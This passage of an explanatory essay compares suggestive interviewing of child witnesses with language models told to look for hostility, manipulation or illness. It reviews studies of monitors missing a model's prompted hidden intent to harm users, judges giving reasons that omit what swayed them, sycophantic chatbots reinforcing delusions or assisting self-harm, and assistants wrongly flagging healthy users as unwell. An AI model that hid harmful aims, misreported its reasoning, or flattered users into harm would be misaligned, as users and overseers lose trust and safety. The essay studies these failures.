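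Adding more security wording sometimes made models catch less phishing. In a separate test, Litvak put a security message in the system prompt, in the request that accompanied each email, or in both. Gemini 3 Flash caught 53% of phishing emails with no security message, 67% with the message only in the request, 98.5% with it only in the system prompt, and 86% with it in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. Litvak does not give false alarm rates for this comparison, so the extra wording could have made the models more careful or just less consistent.

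The models did much better when Litvak told them what evidence to look for. In one family of prompts, Litvak told them to check whether the sender's address and the links in the email used the same domain, the part of a web address that identifies its owner. With its best prompt of this kind, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones. With the general security prompt, it had caught almost all phishing emails but also blocked about 83% of legitimate ones.

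Litvak warns that narrow instructions can harm models that already detect phishing well by leading them to ignore other evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing emails on average with the six general prompts and 90.9% with its best domain prompt. But the domain prompt cut its false alarm rate from 81% to 7%, which most users would probably consider a good tradeoff.

The improvement depended heavily on the emails in the test. The sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate ones, but people often send legitimate emails that link to other companies' sites, such as a shared document or a video call. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails with links like these, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%. Attackers can also register a domain and use it for both the address and the link, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of phishing emails that did this.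 The prompt had taught the models to check whether the domains matched, and they blocked more legitimate emails and caught fewer phishing emails when that evidence was misleading.

### An intention with no visible trace

Careful reading might reveal something suspicious in an email or review, but *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the text seemed to contain no evidence of a hidden intention. Amram gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small chat model, a system prompt saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user. The prompt added that the present situation offered no opportunity, so the model should be helpful, harmless and honest. The model answered 300 everyday moral questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier, both with and without the secret instruction.

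Amram removed answers that contained words such as "harm" or "secret", and answers that a judge model rated as harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. The remaining answers looked like normal advice, and Amram could see no sign of the secret in them.

To test whether models could tell a secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one, Amram showed them both system prompts and one question with its answer, and asked which assistant had written the answer. This detection instruction was very specific, since it stated exactly what might be hidden. Amram added up each model's scores over 30 answers and calculated the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Here, AUC is the probability that a set of answers from the secretly harmful assistant gets a higher "harmful" score than a set from the ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means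 perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.48. The model that had written the answers had an AUC of 0.36, so it gave the ordinary assistant the higher score more often than not. AUC covers all cut-offs, so lowering the cut-off for reporting harm would not have improved either result.

Amram then used the base version of the model, from before its training as an assistant. Instead of asking it a question, Amram measured how probable it found each answer after two different introductions. One described an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user, and the other described an ordinary assistant. For an answer x, the score is:

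score(x) = log P(x | harmful description) − log P(x | ordinary description)

A positive score means that the answer is more probable after the harmful description. A single answer is weak evidence because the difference is usually small. In a related comparison, an answer about using confidential information only recommended considering the risks, benefits and policies. It scored 1.1, meaning that the base model assigned it about three times as much probability when the assistant was described as secretly wanting to harm the user as when it was described as secretly wanting to be the user's friend. Adding the scores of 30 answers combines many small differences, and the AUC for separating the secretly harmful assistant from the ordinary one reached 0.94.

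The answers therefore contained a signal, which a base model from a different family, Qwen, could also detect with an AUC of 0.82. But asking models to find it did not work. When Amram offered GPT-4.1 six possible system prompts instead of two, it chose "no system prompt" for 91% of answers, much as a truth-biased judge believes most statements. The likelihood method identified the right prompt 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% by chance.

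The likelihood method can also mislead when the suspicion is vague. Amram replaced the description of secret harm with one that mentioned only a hidden intention, and the AUC was still 0.95. But the same description perfectly separated ordinary answers from those of an assistant that had been told to express a love of owls and had no hidden intention. It mostly detected that an assistant had received some special instruction. An investigator who tried only that description could have wrongly concluded that the owl-loving assistant was hiding something.

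Amram tested small models whose secret came from a prompt. A hidden aim acquired in training may be harder to detect. The secret also had no visible effect on behaviour, since the assistant with the secret gave harmful answers no more often than the ordinary one when it had chances to cause harm. The method needs many answers from the same source and a fairly exact guess about what is hidden, which someone wondering about a single email from a colleague doesn't have.

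### Naming the intention

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied hidden intentions that do show in a model's answers, such as promoting a product, exploiting a user's emotions or claiming false authority. They had two small models produce answers with and without ten kinds of manipulation, and had other models judge them. One prompt described the kind of manipulation to look for. Another asked only whether the answer contained any hidden intention, which was true of half the answers.

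| Judge | Hit rate, kind named | False alarm rate, kind named | Hit rate, any kind | False alarm rate, any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 11% | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 10% | 80% | 19% |
| o3 | 78% | 10% | 48% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 15% | 98% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 44% | 99% | 90% |

Naming the manipulation helped the judges tell manipulative answers from harmless ones. For GPT-4.1, d' was about 2.5 when the prompt named the manipulation and 1.7 when it did not. Without a name, each judge had to decide what counted as suspicious, and their standards differed widely. Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless answers, while o3 missed more than half of the manipulative ones. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a kind of manipulation that the researchers had not deliberately induced, but Srivastav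 and colleagues say this does not explain all of them.

They also gave the judge descriptions of all ten kinds at once. GPT-5.4 still caught 82% of the manipulative answers, but its false alarm rate was 21%, nearly twice as high as when it looked for one kind. GPT-4.1 caught 91%, slightly more than before, but its false alarm rate almost tripled to 29%. A longer list gives a judge more ways to find fault with a harmless answer. Reasoning did not reliably help either. One model, QwQ-32B, often explained away manipulative answers as harmless in the reasoning it wrote before its verdicts.

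Precision also falls here when manipulative answers are rare, even if the judge knows what to look for. In the category of answers that refuse legitimate requests as unsafe, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases, and 82% of its reports were correct when half of the answers were manipulative. If only 5% were manipulative, about 19% of its reports would be correct at the same hit and false alarm rates. With the general prompt, GPT-5.4's precision would be about 7% if one answer in 100 were manipulative. For half of its reports to be correct at that base rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%.

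The researchers made the manipulation in these answers obvious, and each judge saw a complete exchange. They expect detection to be harder in real conversations, where manipulation may be subtler or develop over many messages. Even defining a harmless answer is difficult there, because appropriate persuasion can look like covert manipulation.

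## Why does it happen, and is it what happened to the witnesses?

A lower criterion describes the extra false alarms that detection instructions cause, but does not explain them. Researchers have studied several mechanisms that might explain them, and most resemble something that interviewers did to children. One prompt could trigger several of these mechanisms at once. Nobody seems to have tested them on an instruction to look for hidden hostility, so the evidence for each comes from other tasks.

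### Accepting the premise

A model can answer "Where is the insult?" as asked only if there is an insult. If there is none, it has to correct the user instead, and models often fail to do this even when they have the information to identify the false premise.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One asked for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, though the car reached customers in 2012. When a request stood alone, each of eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the false claims. The researchers then added ordinary working instructions to the same requests, for example that the user was writing a thesis, wanted about 50 words and needed no further explanation. They tried up to ten versions of each request and counted the claims that a model had corrected before but now went along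 with at least once. Qwen3.5-Plus did so for 19% of the claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 31% and GPT-5.1 for 90%.

A single lapse in ten tries counted as giving way, so these rates overstate how often a model gives way on a single request. Another test, with six of the models, measured how much each kind of instruction contributed. The false claim alone misled these models at most 5% of the time. The table shows how much each added instruction raised the share of answers that treated the claim as true without hedging.

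| Added to the false claim | Average rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's background and purpose | 0.4 |
| A request to be brief | 2.2 |
| An output format | 3.3 |
| A writing style | 6.1 |
| A length limit | 8.9 |
| A hint to add nothing beyond the task | 10.1 |
| All of these together | 32.6 |

The most damaging prompt additions left no room for a correction. When instructed to state the claim as fact and leave out caveats, Gemini 3 Flash complied 97% of the time.

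Earlier results showed that the models had learned the facts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal activity at the words of the false claim was almost identical whether the model corrected the claim or accepted it. This fits the researchers' view that the model detects the error but doesn't correct it, though the similarity can't prove that. Chen, Lin and colleagues got better evidence by adding a pattern of activity associated with correcting, after which the model corrected 58% of the claims it had previously accepted.

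Many detection prompts have the same features. They demand a short answer in a fixed format, perhaps a quotation and a severity score, and forbid commentary, so the model has nowhere to write that the message is harmless. The Sam Stone children faced a similar problem when an interviewer asked whether he had used his hands or scissors. Although these detection prompts resemble the experiment's prompts in form, the models in this experiment could have refuted the claims from what they knew. A model checking a message for resentment has no stored fact that would refute the charge.

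A question can also mislead just by naming an answer. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to classify legal, medical and financial cases. In one case, a customer wanted to know whom to name in a small-claims action after a shop had closed. A neutral question offered all the categories equally, while a slanted one might ask whether this was a consumer matter, when the right category was courts. Seven of the nine models did worse when the question favoured a wrong answer. When it favoured the right one, accuracy rose from 55–62% to 70–90%. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy because the user had expressed no opinion. Larger models were less affected. When the question named a wrong category without giving grounds for it, Mistral 7B was right 28% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 61%.

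The closest thing to a test of "Where is the insult?" is a proofreading study. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 passages, each containing three to seven language errors. One prompt asked "Does this text have errors?" Another said the text had errors and told the model to find them. A third claimed an exact number of errors, two more than the annotators had marked. The table shows how many errors, on average, the models reported above or below the true count.

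| Model | "Does this text have errors?" | "This text has errors—find them." | Told a number two too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 |

The bare presupposition reliably raised the count in only two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by about half an error. A stated number had a far larger effect on the GPT and Claude models, and both GPT models reported exactly that number for every passage. When asked neutrally, GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five false ones, four of them for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A stated number could also lower the count, as it did with GPT-5.4,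 which otherwise reported about seven errors too many.

Yang's results suggest that a model told to find three signs of hostility may well report three. They are weaker evidence about the plain instruction "find the hostility", because every passage in the experiment contained errors. Without error-free controls, the experiment couldn't test what a model does when the prompt wrongly presupposes that there are errors to find.

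### What the user seems to believe

Someone who writes "I think she's angry with me" gives the model an opinion to agree with. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and the rate was about the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

How the user phrases the opinion matters more. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, phrasing right and wrong opinions in 21 ways. Accuracy fell furthest when the prompt presented a wrong answer as one the user and model shared, beginning "We think the answer is" and ending by asking what "we" think. It dropped to 28%, 29 points lower than with no opinion. A wrong answer attributed to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes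 other experiments in which models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. On this evidence, "We both know this is a dig at me" is a riskier prompt than "Is this a dig at me?"

Unlike all the prompts in these experiments, a bare instruction such as "look for hidden hostility" doesn't tell the model which answer is right. At most it implies that someone has a reason to look. Whether that counts as a belief for the model to defer to depends on why models defer at all.

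The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer another, that a model treats any claim in its prompt as evidence and gives some claims too much weight. The researchers took questions that four recent models had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models often adopted the wrong answer whoever the source was. They followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more than the user, and the user somewhat more than an unspecified third party. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the more credible source's.

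Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If the models had been seeking the user's approval, the user's false belief should have shifted their answers less when only the grader would see them, but it shifted them by about the same amount in both conditions.

*BASIL* (2025) found a bigger role for the user. Stating the user's belief in an outcome moved models' estimates towards it much further than stating a third party's belief, which barely moved them. Both studies found that a user influences models more than an unspecified outsider does. They disagree about how much more, possibly because they used different models and measures.

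If models do treat claims as evidence, they could also take a bare detection instruction as weak evidence that hostility is likely. They could then raise false alarms without any wish to please. Nobody appears to have tested this with a setup like the private grader's, in which the person who gave the instruction could not see the result. If false alarms fell under that condition, the wish to please would be part of the cause.

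The mechanism also makes this kind of error hard to remove, because reducing a model's deference can also make it less willing to accept good information. When users suggested answers that were right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted them 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user had a similar side effect. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophancy, and the models also became less willing to accept good corrections.

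Interviewers in the McMartin case gave similar evidence when they told a child that all the classmates had already talked. A child might accept this as information or give in to pressure to conform. Pressure seems to have influenced the children more, since praise and disappointment added far more false accusations than suggestive questions produced alone. In Seo and colleagues' experiment with models, by contrast, varying the social pressure, the user's expertise or the user's authority changed accuracy by two points at most. But their high-pressure prompt imitated an interviewer poorly, because it asked the model not to disappoint the user "with a wrong answer", which could encourage accuracy as much as agreement. Pressure applied after an answer can have a strong effect, as it did when Wu's models gave up a choice they had just defended.

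### Rewards for finding something

Training may reward a model for finding problems, much as praise rewards a witness for making accusations. Shapira and colleagues cite research showing that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user, as do models trained to predict people's preferences. Training on these ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. If raters also prefer a review that lists six problems to one that reports none, the same process would teach a model to find problems.

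There seems to be no direct evidence that this stage of training increases false alarms. A good test would count false alarms on clean controls in the same model before and after it. A stronger test would also vary how much the raters reward long lists of findings. Some results are consistent with the idea but don't establish it. For example, GPT-5.4 reported seven more errors per passage than the annotators had marked, even when Yang used a neutral prompt. But annotators may mark only necessary corrections, and a model that also suggests stylistic improvements will exceed their count.

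There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. A preference for pleasing answers could just as easily teach a model to reassure people that a curt message is friendly, and many lie detection experiments do find a truth bias, a tendency to judge statements honest. We also can't assume that results about agreeing with false claims apply to other behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that agreeing with false claims shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or validating a user's moral views, although people call all three sycophancy.

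The timing of the rewards also differs. Interviewers rewarded a child during the interview, so the child could learn what that adult wanted. A developer rewards a model months before anyone writes the detection instruction, and the reward changes the model itself. A habit acquired in training would persist without further rewards, just as the reinforced children in the study by Garven, Wood and Malpass kept making their allegations after the rewards had stopped.

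### Reasons that leave out the cause

When a model reports hostility because of its instruction, it will usually cite a word in the text, such as "finally", as its reason rather than the instruction.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often models name the real influence on a verdict. They asked six older models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. The texts carried invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else. The swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 percentage points, and the model never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's choices between factual explanations shifted by 30 points, and it never mentioned the dates either.

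Two models were partial exceptions. When they compared factual explanations, the dates appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3 235B's. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so the dates influenced them despite being mentioned. With creative writing, the same models mentioned the dates 0% and 5% of the time and still showed shifts of about 30 points. A date may be a fair reason to prefer one factual explanation over another, which makes it easier to cite there than as a reason to prefer a story.

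This mechanism makes a false alarm look well founded but doesn't cause it. The model's stated reason concerns the message and leaves out the prompt, so reading it won't show what the instruction did. Finding that out requires running the same message with and without the instruction.

The Sam Stone children also supplied details that supported their accusations, and adults found the most detailed false account the most credible. Explanations have a similar effect on models that check other models' work. Cai and colleagues took wrong answers that their judge models had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation. When they added a plausible explanation, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of these answers, compared with 10% when the added text had no specific content. More persuasive rhetoric didn't increase the effect.

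The similarity between the models and the children does not extend to belief. Some of the children may have come to remember what they described, but a model can produce an explanation that fits its verdict without having any false memory.

### Treating missing evidence as suspicious

A checker that requires proof of innocence will find most innocent material suspicious. The restaurant study shows how this can happen. In every condition, Chen and colleagues gave the model overseers a detection instruction, telling them that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims against customer reviews. Each step up in the detail of the account of the assistant's work multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44, probably because a more detailed account contains more claims to verify. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, since the longest account caused no more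 rejections than the next longest.

In the versions without labels, the checkers explained about 60% of their wrongful rejections by saying they could not tell which restaurant a review described. That figure alone would be weak evidence, because models often leave the real influence out of the reasons they give. But when the researchers labeled each review with its restaurant, this complaint disappeared and the odds of a wrongful rejection fell by about two-thirds.

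The labels did not remove the effect of detail. As the account grew more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that Gemma 3 wrongly rejected still rose from 5% to 30%, and Qwen3-Next's share rose from 25% to 65%. Two Claude Opus models hardly reacted to the detail, so this weakness does not affect all models. Qwen3-Next, the worst case, reported nearly the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

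Extra text doesn't always make judges more suspicious, since Cai and colleagues' judges accepted more when given explanations. Chen and colleagues may have found the opposite because they had told their checkers to expect mistakes. The effect may also depend on whether a judge can connect the text with what it is judging. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation written for a different item, all 14 judges became more inclined to reject, and wrongful rejections rose by 31 points. Neither study tested whether these differences explain the opposite results.

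Very few private messages prove that the sender meant well, so a model told to find hostility may treat a lack of warmth as hostility.

The McMartin interviewers made the same mistake when they took a child's "no" as a sign that the child had been abused but had not said so yet. Under that rule, nothing an unharmed child said could count in favour of the accused teachers. In this comparison, the model closely resembles the interviewer rather than the child.

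### Claims the model cannot check

People sometimes accept a claim because they know nothing that contradicts it. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) propose that models do this too, and compare it with the suggestibility of children. In their example, a model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two figures should not add up to more than 100%.

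To test the idea, they asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions and had it produce ten candidate answers to each. They then asked about every candidate separately and added up the model's confidence:

total confidence = f(answer 1) + f(answer 2) + … + f(answer 10)

Here f is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that an answer is correct, and the calculation gives less weight to answers that repeat each other. If a model's beliefs were consistent, the total would be about 1 when it knew the answer and nearer 0 when it recognized that it didn't. But the totals were higher on average for the questions Qwen3-8B got wrong, so it was more likely to accept several incompatible answers when it probably knew least.

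The total also provides a correction. Dividing the confidence in the main answer by the total, whenever the total is above 1, lowers confidence that the model would have given to almost anything:

adjusted confidence = f(main answer) ÷ max(1, total confidence)

With this adjustment, the average gap between Qwen3-8B's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.17. That supports the idea that part of the original confidence came from merely seeing the claim.

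A model usually can't know a sender's mood. It might agree that "Thanks for finally sending this" expresses resentment, and agree just as readily in separate conversations that it expresses relief or haste. If so, its agreement about resentment is weak evidence of resentment. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested facts, not moods, and had to use wrong answers as a rough sign of ignorance, but their result fits the finding by Shahriar and colleagues that wording had the most influence on flaws that were hard to see.

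This mechanism is the closest to suggestibility in the ordinary sense, because the question supplies an answer that the respondent lacks. But the Sam Stone children had seen that he damaged nothing, so the interviewers' suggestions overrode something they had once known, whereas Qwen3-8B often didn't have such knowledge in the first place.

### A witness or an investigator?

A child questioned weeks after an event has only a memory to consult, while a model has the whole message in its prompt. This makes some of the model's errors much easier to catch. Anyone can reread "Thanks for finally sending this" and confirm that it mentions no missed deadlines, but nobody could check a child's memory of Sam Stone's visit this way. Other errors are harder to catch, because rereading the message can't settle whether the sender is resentful.

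Suggestion can also do lasting harm to a witness, because a later interviewer can't recover what the child would have said before the suggestive questions. A user can get a reading unaffected by the detection instruction by leaving it out of a new conversation, but only if nobody has stored the first result. If an assistant saves a note that a colleague is hostile, the note will enter later conversations as a new claim. Shapira and colleagues found that models gave particular weight to the output of a lookup tool, so they might trust such a note more than the same claim from a user.

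The comparison's greatest weakness is that the child and the model have different roles. The child was the source of the evidence, while a model with a detection instruction receives evidence from someone else, decides what to look for in it and judges it. The model is closer to an interviewer who has heard that abuse took place, or a detective who has heard that the suspect is guilty.

Psychologists have tested how such expectations affect people. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had 52 people question 52 suspects about a mock theft that only some of the suspects had committed. The researchers led some interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty and others to expect that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and were more inclined to judge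 the suspect guilty. They put particular pressure on innocent suspects.

In *"He's Guilty!"*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) used signal detection theory to compare how police investigators and students judged who was lying. Training and experience made people more likely to answer "deceit" but no better at telling lies from truths. Many of the models described above changed in the same way when their prompts stressed suspicion.

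Forensic examiners offer an even closer parallel because, like a model, they have the evidence in view and don't have to rely on memory. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had declared a match years earlier. This time the experts were told that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a suspect. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original verdict. Five people are too few to establish a rate, and the expectation here made them report fewer matches, not more. But a statement about the case was enough to change what most of them concluded from the same prints.

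Models also look for evidence the way biased investigators do. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which the player has to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing further sequences. A player who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess that the numbers must rise by two and propose 8, 10, 12. But that sequence would also fit a rule that allowed any rising numbers. To tell the two rules apart, the player has to propose a sequence that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 9. The eleven models often proposed sequences that fitted their guess. Instructions that psychologists had designed to counter this habit in people raised the share of rules the models discovered from 42% to 56%.

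A model that has guessed that a message is hostile could go wrong in the same way, by collecting every curt phrase without comparing the message with what a friendly but busy person would write. Jhaveri and colleagues tested number rules, not accusations, so this is an analogy. But the improvement they found does suggest that part of the problem lies in how a model searches, which an instruction can change.

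The interviewing research is still useful for judging how people word their questions to models. It shows the danger of naming the answer, offering only options that imply guilt, and trusting an account because it is detailed. It is less useful for explaining what happens inside the model. A model has no childhood memory to alter, and social pressure may matter less than the information in the prompt and the form of the answer.

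The parallel with investigators also has a limit. In the experiment by Kassin and colleagues, people who heard only the recordings thought suspects sounded more defensive when their interrogator had expected guilt. The expectation had changed the suspects' behaviour and so created some of the evidence against them. A model reading a stored message can't affect what the sender wrote, but an assistant talking to the person it suspects can affect how that person responds.

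## What happens when a chat assistant is told to watch its users?

A chat assistant that looks for signs of illness in its users differs from a code reviewer or a spam filter because the person it suspects reads what it writes. The best-documented example is Anthropic's assistant, Claude. On 31 July 2025, Anthropic added a detection instruction to the system prompt for Claude's website and apps. It told Claude to notice signs that someone might unknowingly have symptoms such as mania (a state of abnormally high energy and confidence), psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. Claude was then supposed to avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs and to share its concerns openly, and it could suggest talking to a professional or someone the person trusted. The instruction also told Claude to stay vigilant "even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking".

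### The harm it is meant to prevent

Chatbots have reinforced some users' delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some users had developed pseudoscientific theories, some thought they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

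More than 70% of the chatbots' messages to these users were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Chatbots described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations, so developers have reason to worry about how a conversation develops even when it starts harmlessly.

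These conversations show that the harm is real, but they don't show that an instruction to watch for illness would have prevented it. Most were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers left out conversations with no sign of delusion, so they had no control group. An instruction not to endorse implausible beliefs might also have helped, without asking the chatbot to look for symptoms.

Some evidence suggests that system prompts can help with related problems. In testing, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and it reported that changes to the system prompt largely fixed this. That result concerns how Claude responds to people who mention suicide, which is easier to notice than an illness the person doesn't know about.

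### How Anthropic changed the wording

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) gives the dated text of each version up to April 2026, and the company has published separate pages for later models. The table shows how the instruction developed.

| Date | Model | What the prompt told Claude |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Nothing about watching for symptoms |
| 31 July 2025 | Opus 4 | Watch for growing detachment from reality, even after a harmless start |
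| 19 November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Watch for any mental health issue, but don't count reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | As in November, but make no claims about anyone's mental state and name no diagnosis the person hasn't disclosed |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | As in November, but diagnose nobody |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | As for Fable 5 |

The May version in Anthropic's *System Prompts* already instructed Claude to be suspicious in other ways. Claude had to be alert to "red flags" in a message and not interpret people charitably if they seemed to have questionable intentions.

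Anthropic kept the phrase about seemingly harmless thinking in its prompts for new models until October 2025 and dropped it in November. The phrase made sense as a description of delusions that develop slowly. But it also meant that Claude should not be reassured by a harmless start, and harmless messages are the main evidence an ordinary user can give that they are well. The McMartin interviewers discounted children's denials in much the same way.

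The November version also widened the search beyond detachment from reality to "any mental health issues that might only become clear as a conversation develops". A wider search can cause more false alarms, as it did when Srivastav and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for ten kinds of manipulation instead of one. Nobody seems to have tested whether Anthropic's change had a similar effect.

The sentence about reasonable disagreement was new too. Anthropic's prompt doesn't explain it, but it is probably meant to stop Claude from treating an argument as a symptom. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. If Claude treats its own statements as the conflicting evidence, any user who keeps insisting Claude is wrong will seem to fit the definition.

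Claude can mistake real news from a user for fantasy because its training data stops at a certain date. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July. A user who told Claude that government rules had taken its newest version offline might have sounded paranoid. Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes these events because they happened after Opus 5's training data ended, and tells Claude not to deny them.

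The sentence about disagreement gives limited protection, because Claude still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable when it is one of the two parties. The sentence also doesn't cover excitement, unusual religious beliefs or fiction, any of which could look like a symptom.

Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Fable 5* (2026) goes further by telling Claude not to make claims about anyone's mental state or motives, noting that Claude depends on what the user says and can't verify it. Claude must still watch for symptoms and share its concerns, but without naming a condition. This should make false alarms less upsetting, but it may not make them less likely. The prompt also tells Claude not to go back over the conversation when it raises a concern, which leaves less room for confabulated reasons but gives the user less to dispute.

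Claude may still speculate about other people's motives if a user specifically asks, for example by pasting in a colleague's message and asking whether it is hostile.

Anthropic applied the wider limit to only some later models. Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes the limit in full, but the prompt for Opus 5 says only that Claude can't diagnose anyone. Both prompts keep the instruction to remain vigilant and the sentence about disagreement.

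### The reminder and the complaints

Anthropic also repeats instructions during long conversations by adding a "long conversation reminder" to the end of the user's message. Its system prompts have mentioned the reminder since 29 September 2025, when the stated reason was that Claude might forget its instructions as a conversation went on. The reminder was still in use in September 2026, according to the prompt for Fable 5.1.

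The published prompts don't include the reminder's text, so its changes are harder to date. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a public record of changes to the prompts, found a similar gap. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), he describes a response from Claude about rules for ending conversations that were no longer in its published prompt.

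UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes text that users saw in Claude's reasoning during long conversations. The text matches three paragraphs of the system prompt from 31 July 2025. One told Claude not to begin by praising the user's question or idea, another told it to evaluate theories critically instead of agreeing with them, and the third told it to watch for mental health symptoms. A user could therefore find that Claude had become cooler, more critical and more concerned about their mental health partway through a friendly conversation.

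The magazine complains that this makes Claude suspicious of ordinary users. It compares the reminder to an order to stop being friendly to a customer and watch for signs of problems. People excited about an idea would be especially likely to cause a false alarm, since excitement and ambitious plans are also signs of mania. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, which is written in the voice of an AI companion, says many users began getting the reminders again in 2026.

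These complaints are users' own accounts, so they can't establish how often Claude expressed concern about someone who was well, and nobody seems to have published a false alarm rate for the instruction. People who received an unwelcome remark about their mental health are also more likely to write about their experience than people who didn't. Some users may have mistaken the loss of praise for suspicion, because the same reminder caused both.

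It is also hard to tell which of Claude's remarks come from the instruction. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (May 2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude was telling users to sleep. The system prompt tells Claude to care about users' physical wellbeing, but nobody has established a link between that line and the advice to sleep.

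Anthropic's tests don't settle how often false alarms happen. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. But a model can answer such a request and still wrongly suggest that the user is unwell.

### How many warnings would be false?

Even a fairly accurate assistant would give many false warnings if few of its users were ill. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that an assistant notices 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements. The number of false flags for each true one is:

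false flags per true flag = (share without signs × false alarm rate) ÷ (share with signs × hit rate)

= (0.9993 × 0.01) ÷ (0.0007 × 0.90) ≈ 16

The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI's estimate is far too low. The next table shows how the result changes if the signs are ten times as common, or if the false alarm rate is a tenth as high, with the hit rate kept at 90%.

| Users with signs | False alarm rate | True flags per million users | False flags per million users | False flags per true flag |
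|---|---|---|---|---|
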